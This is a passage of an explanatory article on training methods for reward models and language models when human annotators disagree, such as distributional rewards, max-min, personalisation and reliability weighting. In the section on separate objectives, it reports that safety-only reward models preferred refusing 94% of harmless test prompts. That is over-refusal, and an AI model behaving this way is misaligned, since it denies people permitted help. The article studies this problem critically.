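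Developers can also write rules that tell a model to stay neutral. Deliberate choices can override a model's default lean. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* tested two models that their developers had built to be partisan, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT, and they mostly gave left-leaning and right-leaning recommendations, respectively. None of the experiments above compares the same model trained with and without a neutrality rule, so they can't show how much such rules contribute to the balance in ordinary chatbots. A rule to present several views fits what PRISM's annotators preferred, but a rule to avoid controversial subjects would conflict with their strong dislike of answers that decline to engage.

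## Training methods that handle the disagreement explicitly

Ordinary training resolves conflicting labels with a voting rule that nobody chose. Several newer methods replace it with a rule the developer can inspect, but most of them need more information than a pooled dataset usually contains.

### A spread of scores for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the ordinary pooled labels and changed what the reward model outputs. In distributional preference learning, each response gets a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and treats the score as a draw from a bell curve. The loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is

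−log Φ( [ μ(y⁺) − μ(y⁻) ] / √( s(y⁺)² + s(y⁻)² ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Wide spreads pull the predicted preference towards 50%. A second, categorical version gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

The spread represents hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it should remain even with unlimited labels. To measure how much hidden context a dataset contains, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate the share of variation in scores that the responses themselves explain:

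r² = variance of μ / ( variance of μ + average of s² )

On HH-RLHF, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. It fell sharply when the labelling instructions conflicted, even though the model had no access to them. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three sets of labels, so r² is more useful for comparing datasets under one method than as an absolute measure.

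A reward model can detect the conflict and still favor harmful replies. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked replies by average score, both versions of their reward model chose the harmful reply to a jailbreak more often than an ordinary reward model did. Results improved when they instead ranked replies by 1st-percentile score, the level that a reply's score falls below only 1% of the time.

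| Reward model trained on both kinds of label | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With 187 test pairs, the best result means 25 harmful choices instead of 47, at a cost of two points of helpfulness accuracy.

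Suppose a harmful reply has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model predicts that 63% of labels favour the harmful reply. But the harmful reply's low end is −5.0, against −0.2 for the refusal, so the cautious rule picks the refusal.

However, we can't tell from a single pair which reply has the wider spread. Swapping the two standard deviations leaves the predicted preference at 63%, but the cautious rule then picks the harmful reply. HH-RLHF has only two replies per prompt, so the model has to learn from other prompts which kinds of reply divide annotators.

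Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a related result, that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same number, changes none of the predictions. They fix this by adding two coarse labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds them 84% and 50% of the time, only a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1 fit. Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better trained language models on four datasets with split votes. Those datasets had no suitable quality labels, so they generated the labels with other reward models and AI judges, whose values could affect the estimated spread.

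The developer still has to decide how cautious to be. Ranking responses by the lowest 1% of utilities gives a small group nearly a veto. That seems sensible for jailbreaks, and it would favour telling students about Pell Grants if the model learned the students' utilities accurately. On a political question, it would favour whatever answer nobody strongly dislikes.

### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* aims for average utility without any information about annotators. It replaces the logistic loss with a count of the labels that the reward model contradicts. The loss for each pair is

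−sign( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) )

which is −1 if the scores agree with the label and +1 if they don't. This function jumps at zero, so training uses a smooth approximation.

The motivation is that ordinary training gives too little weight to people with strong preferences. For linear rewards and normally distributed feature differences, the paper proves that the learned reward weights each annotator by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the annotator picks a given response. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when an annotator is equally likely to pick either response, and about 0.01 when the annotator is 99% likely to pick one of them.

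The sign estimator ranks responses correctly if people's utilities vary symmetrically around the average, because the majority on each pair then prefers the response with the higher average utility. When every response can have its own score, minimising the number of contradicted labels is the same as using Kemeny's voting rule. In the five-annotator example, Kemeny's rule puts the full answer first, and its ranking contradicts four of the fifteen labels, one fewer than the Borda order.

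But with only two responses, the sign estimator picks the same winner as ordinary training. It would still leave out the Pell Grant, because the utilities in that example aren't symmetric.

The experiments used 43,834 response pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF and 200 simulated people, whose choices GPT-4o-mini generated from real Americans' survey answers. These people's preferences were not constrained to fit the method's symmetry assumption. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from about 13% to under 8%. It also beat a method that tracked which labels came from the same person and sorted people into groups. The experiments tested reward models with linear scores, so they don't show how a language model trained on those scores would behave. A developer who adopts the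 method chooses average utility as the goal and accepts the symmetry assumption, which pooled labels can't confirm.

### Response times and split votes

Choices alone don't reveal how strongly someone prefers an option, but the time they take to choose might. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. The model treats a decision as a random walk that drifts towards the better option, at a speed equal to the difference in utility, and ends when it reaches a boundary at b or −b. Strong preferences therefore produce fast decisions. If everyone has the same boundary, the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with κ = 2b.

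In the student-aid example with b = 3, leaving the grant out gets 52% of the labels, so ordinary training favours it. But low-income students decide in 3.0 units of time on average, while high-income students take 8.7. Echenique and colleagues prove that weighting choices by a suitable function of response time recovers the average utility difference, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice.

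Tests of the method used simulated data and people's choices between payments at different times. The method is harder to apply to chatbot answers, because a long answer takes longer to read no matter how strongly the annotator feels about it. Standard preference datasets also don't record response times, although collecting them would cost almost nothing.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead use several labels per pair to train a small set of reward models. The weighted share of models that prefer a response should match the share of annotators who do. If 60% of annotators prefer a refusal, models with 60% of the total weight should too. They prove that keeping the average squared error below ε takes a number of models proportional to 1/ε, and that developers can drop extreme models without losing much accuracy. In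 tests, these sets matched the annotators' split more closely than the best single reward that picks one winner per pair.

A developer can then train one language model per reward model and choose among them at random for each request. With the 60–40 split, users would get refusals about 60% of the time, whereas a single model at β = 0.1 would refuse 98% of the time. The developer could also show users several answers, combine them into one, or pick the model that fits a user's stated preference. The method includes no rule for choosing among these options. Its reward models also don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, since many different populations could produce the same split votes.

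### Linking labels from the same person

Shirali and colleagues propose a correction to DPO that requires knowing that two labels came from the same person, but not who that person is. In the 60–40 split, if every annotator chose a refusal 60% of the time, someone who judged the pair twice would choose it both times with probability 36%. If instead 60% of annotators always chose it and the rest never did, that probability would be 60%. The difference measures how much people disagree with one another, which unlinked labels can't reveal. Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, because a network can learn these probabilities from linked labels on different pairs.

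The corrected loss replaces DPO's predicted preference σ(h), where h is the implicit reward gap, with

σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V

Here V is the variance of the reward gap across annotators, and α sets the strength of the correction. When h is positive, σ″(h) is negative, so disagreement lowers the predicted preference and the model needs a larger gap to fit the same labels. In a small simulation with three types of annotator, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise answer, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward. The correction worked better when α was larger than the theoretical value of 1. Shirali and colleagues didn't test it on a language model.

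The correction is only an approximation, but an exact method exists if one annotator of every type labels every pair. It trains only on the pairs where all n types agree, using the loss −log σ(n · h). This works because the odds of everyone choosing one response rather than the other are the product of the individual odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of the individual reward gaps, or n times their average.

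Discarding the pairs on which types disagree also wastes data. If three types choose refusal 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, all three agree on only 9% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that depends on the responses only through the trained and reference models' probabilities must discard the disputed pairs to find the best policy for average reward.

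A test of the exact method on Llama-3-8B used HH-RLHF pairs relabelled by three simulated annotator types that preferred different response lengths. Agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. The unanimous labels came from redrawing the simulated choices until all three types agreed, which nobody can do with real annotators.

Shirali and colleagues consider it more practical to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores and use the averages to relabel the data for DPO. This uses all the labels, but the developer has to decide which types to recognise and how much each should count.

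### Separate objectives and weighted data

If developers know which instruction produced each label, they can train a reward model for each objective and combine the scores with a stated weight w:

r = w · r_safe + (1 − w) · r_help

*MPO* (2025) describes a weighted combination of objectives as one of two common ways to handle diverse preferences. In the earlier merger, refusal scores higher when the reward model trained on dataset A has a weight above 28%. The developer sets that weight directly, so collecting another 100,000 labels for B wouldn't automatically make the chatbot less cautious.

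Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, though. In the merger, refusal wins by 0.67 when w is one half, because A's model has the larger score gap. A developer who wants the objectives to count equally has to decide how to put their scores on a common scale.

The developer could require a minimum safety score and choose the most helpful answer that meets it. This is stricter than weighting safety against helpfulness, because extra helpfulness can't compensate for a safety score below the minimum. But it depends on the safety model scoring answers accurately. The harmless-only reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained preferred a refusal on 94% of XSTest's safe prompts, so a minimum based on their scores could block many harmless answers.

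Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, weight each label individually, without needing to know the label's source. They start with a small target set of trusted comparisons. After training a reward model on the weighted pool, they calculate how a slight change to each weight would affect the model's loss on the target set. They then adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and repeat.

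In one test, the pool was 155,577 Arena votes and the target set was 6,796 comparisons on maths, science and coding. Weighting reduced the loss on unseen comparisons of that kind from 0.663 to 0.557 (guessing gives 0.693). In other tests, weighting mostly repaired the damage from adding suspected bot votes. It also made a mixture of human and Gemini labels more useful than either source alone, whereas the unweighted mixture did no better than the human labels. Weights learned with a half-billion-parameter model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters.

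None of these experiments tested a conflict between groups' values. But in principle, the same procedure would reduce the weight of any label that makes the model worse at predicting the target set. If dataset A's annotators labelled the target set, B's conflicting labels would lose influence, no matter how many there were. The developer's main decision is therefore who labels the target set, because its few thousand comparisons can determine how much weight all the other labels get.

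### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

maximise over π: (lowest average reward of any group) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The method needs several labels from each user, but the groups don't have to be known in advance. It assigns each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the labels from its assigned users, and repeats both steps. The language model is then trained on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

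In one experiment, researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with opposed tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's preferences with 70.4% accuracy. That accuracy fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42.0%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, on three such pairs of groups. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original according to GPT-4, averaged over the three pairs.

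| Training method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, A twice as large | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, A ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The max-min reward models learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the second row is the fairest comparison. Group B's advantage there is about four points, which could be chance because each evaluation used only 50 prompts.

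Max-min works best when one response can satisfy everyone. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward produced positive but wordy reviews, while max-min produced reviews that were both positive and short. One response can't satisfy everyone when some annotators want a request refused and others want it fulfilled.

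More fundamentally, max-min compares how well off different groups are, which preference labels don't reveal. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't change its predicted choices, but it can change which group counts as worst off. With the student-aid utilities and no KL penalty, the max-min policy mentions the grant 45% of the time. Adding 1 to all of the high-income students' scores raises this to 100%, and subtracting 1 lowers it to 0%.

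Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums avoid this dependence on arbitrary constants. A developer using max-min must therefore choose a zero point for each group. A natural choice is to measure each group's gain over the reference model. But if the reference model mentions the grant half the time, any change hurts one group, so max-min would leave the model unchanged.

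### Personalised rewards and echo chambers

Methods that account for diverse preferences can still give everyone the same answer, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for learning what each user wants instead. For each user, a developer can store a numerical profile, train a small set of extra weights, or put the user's preferences in the prompt. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks.

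The best-known objection to personalisation is that it could create echo chambers. If a model learns that someone prefers answers that confirm their beliefs, it may keep giving such answers. Halpern and colleagues kept their sets of reward models small partly for this reason. Gârbacea adds that a detailed profile could help a model manipulate its user, and that satisfying people's current preferences too well could discourage them from reconsidering those preferences.

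She proposes limiting what can vary. Tone, length and format would adapt freely, and value-laden topics would require transparency and user control. Factual accuracy and protections against harm would stay the same for everyone. She also argues that shared models carry the opposite risk, citing research in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%.

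Her paper makes an argument without running an experiment, and it doesn't measure how often personalised chatbots create echo chambers. The concern is realistic, though, because the Mistral model changed its political answers depending on the user's stated party. The limits are hardest to apply where people disagree about what is a fact and what is a value, and in those cases the developer has to decide which is which.

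### Treating disagreement as error

Noise-robust methods start from the opposite assumption, that each pair has one correct label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each recorded label is correct:

c = pη / [ pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) ]

Here p is the probability the current model assigns to the recorded preference, and η is the annotator's estimated reliability. Training weights the recorded label by c and the opposite label by 1 − c. The new estimate of η is the average of c over all the annotator's labels. When c is below one half, training mostly pushes the model toward the response the annotator rejected.

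This makes sense for a careless annotator, but it can erase a consistent minority. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer refusing a certain kind of request and 40% always prefer answering it. Suppose also that the model starts with no preference between the two, gives every annotator a reliability of 90%, and fits the new weights exactly in each round.

| Round | Predicted preference for refusing | Estimated reliability of the minority |
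|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 90% |
| 3 | 65% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 49% |
| 7 | 99% | 2% |

The majority's small lead makes the minority look slightly unreliable, so the method gives the minority's labels less weight, which increases the lead. By the seventh round, it counts nearly all of the minority's labels as votes for refusing. If the data contain no annotator identities and the method estimates one reliability for everyone, the prediction settles near 62% instead. Annotator identities therefore make it easier for this method to overrule a minority, although other methods can use them to protect one.

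RE-PO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B from 28.5% to 35.5%. On MultiPref, where it estimated the reliability of each of 227 annotators, it raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%. But AlpacaEval uses a single AI judge, so these gains don't show whether the annotators with low estimated reliability were careless or wanted something different. In the experiments that checked the reliability estimates, Cao and colleagues treated GPT-4o's choice as the correct label.

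*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in labels for hateful and offensive posts. When two annotators outvote a third, the third may have different values or may have misread the post. Asking the same person again can help, because someone who clicked the wrong button will probably change their answer, while someone with a different preference will probably repeat it. But someone who misunderstood the instructions may also repeat their answer, so consistency doesn't prove that a label reflects a value.

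Noise-robust training suits questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a piece of code runs. For questions about tone, politics or acceptable risk, a developer who uses it is deciding that the majority is right.
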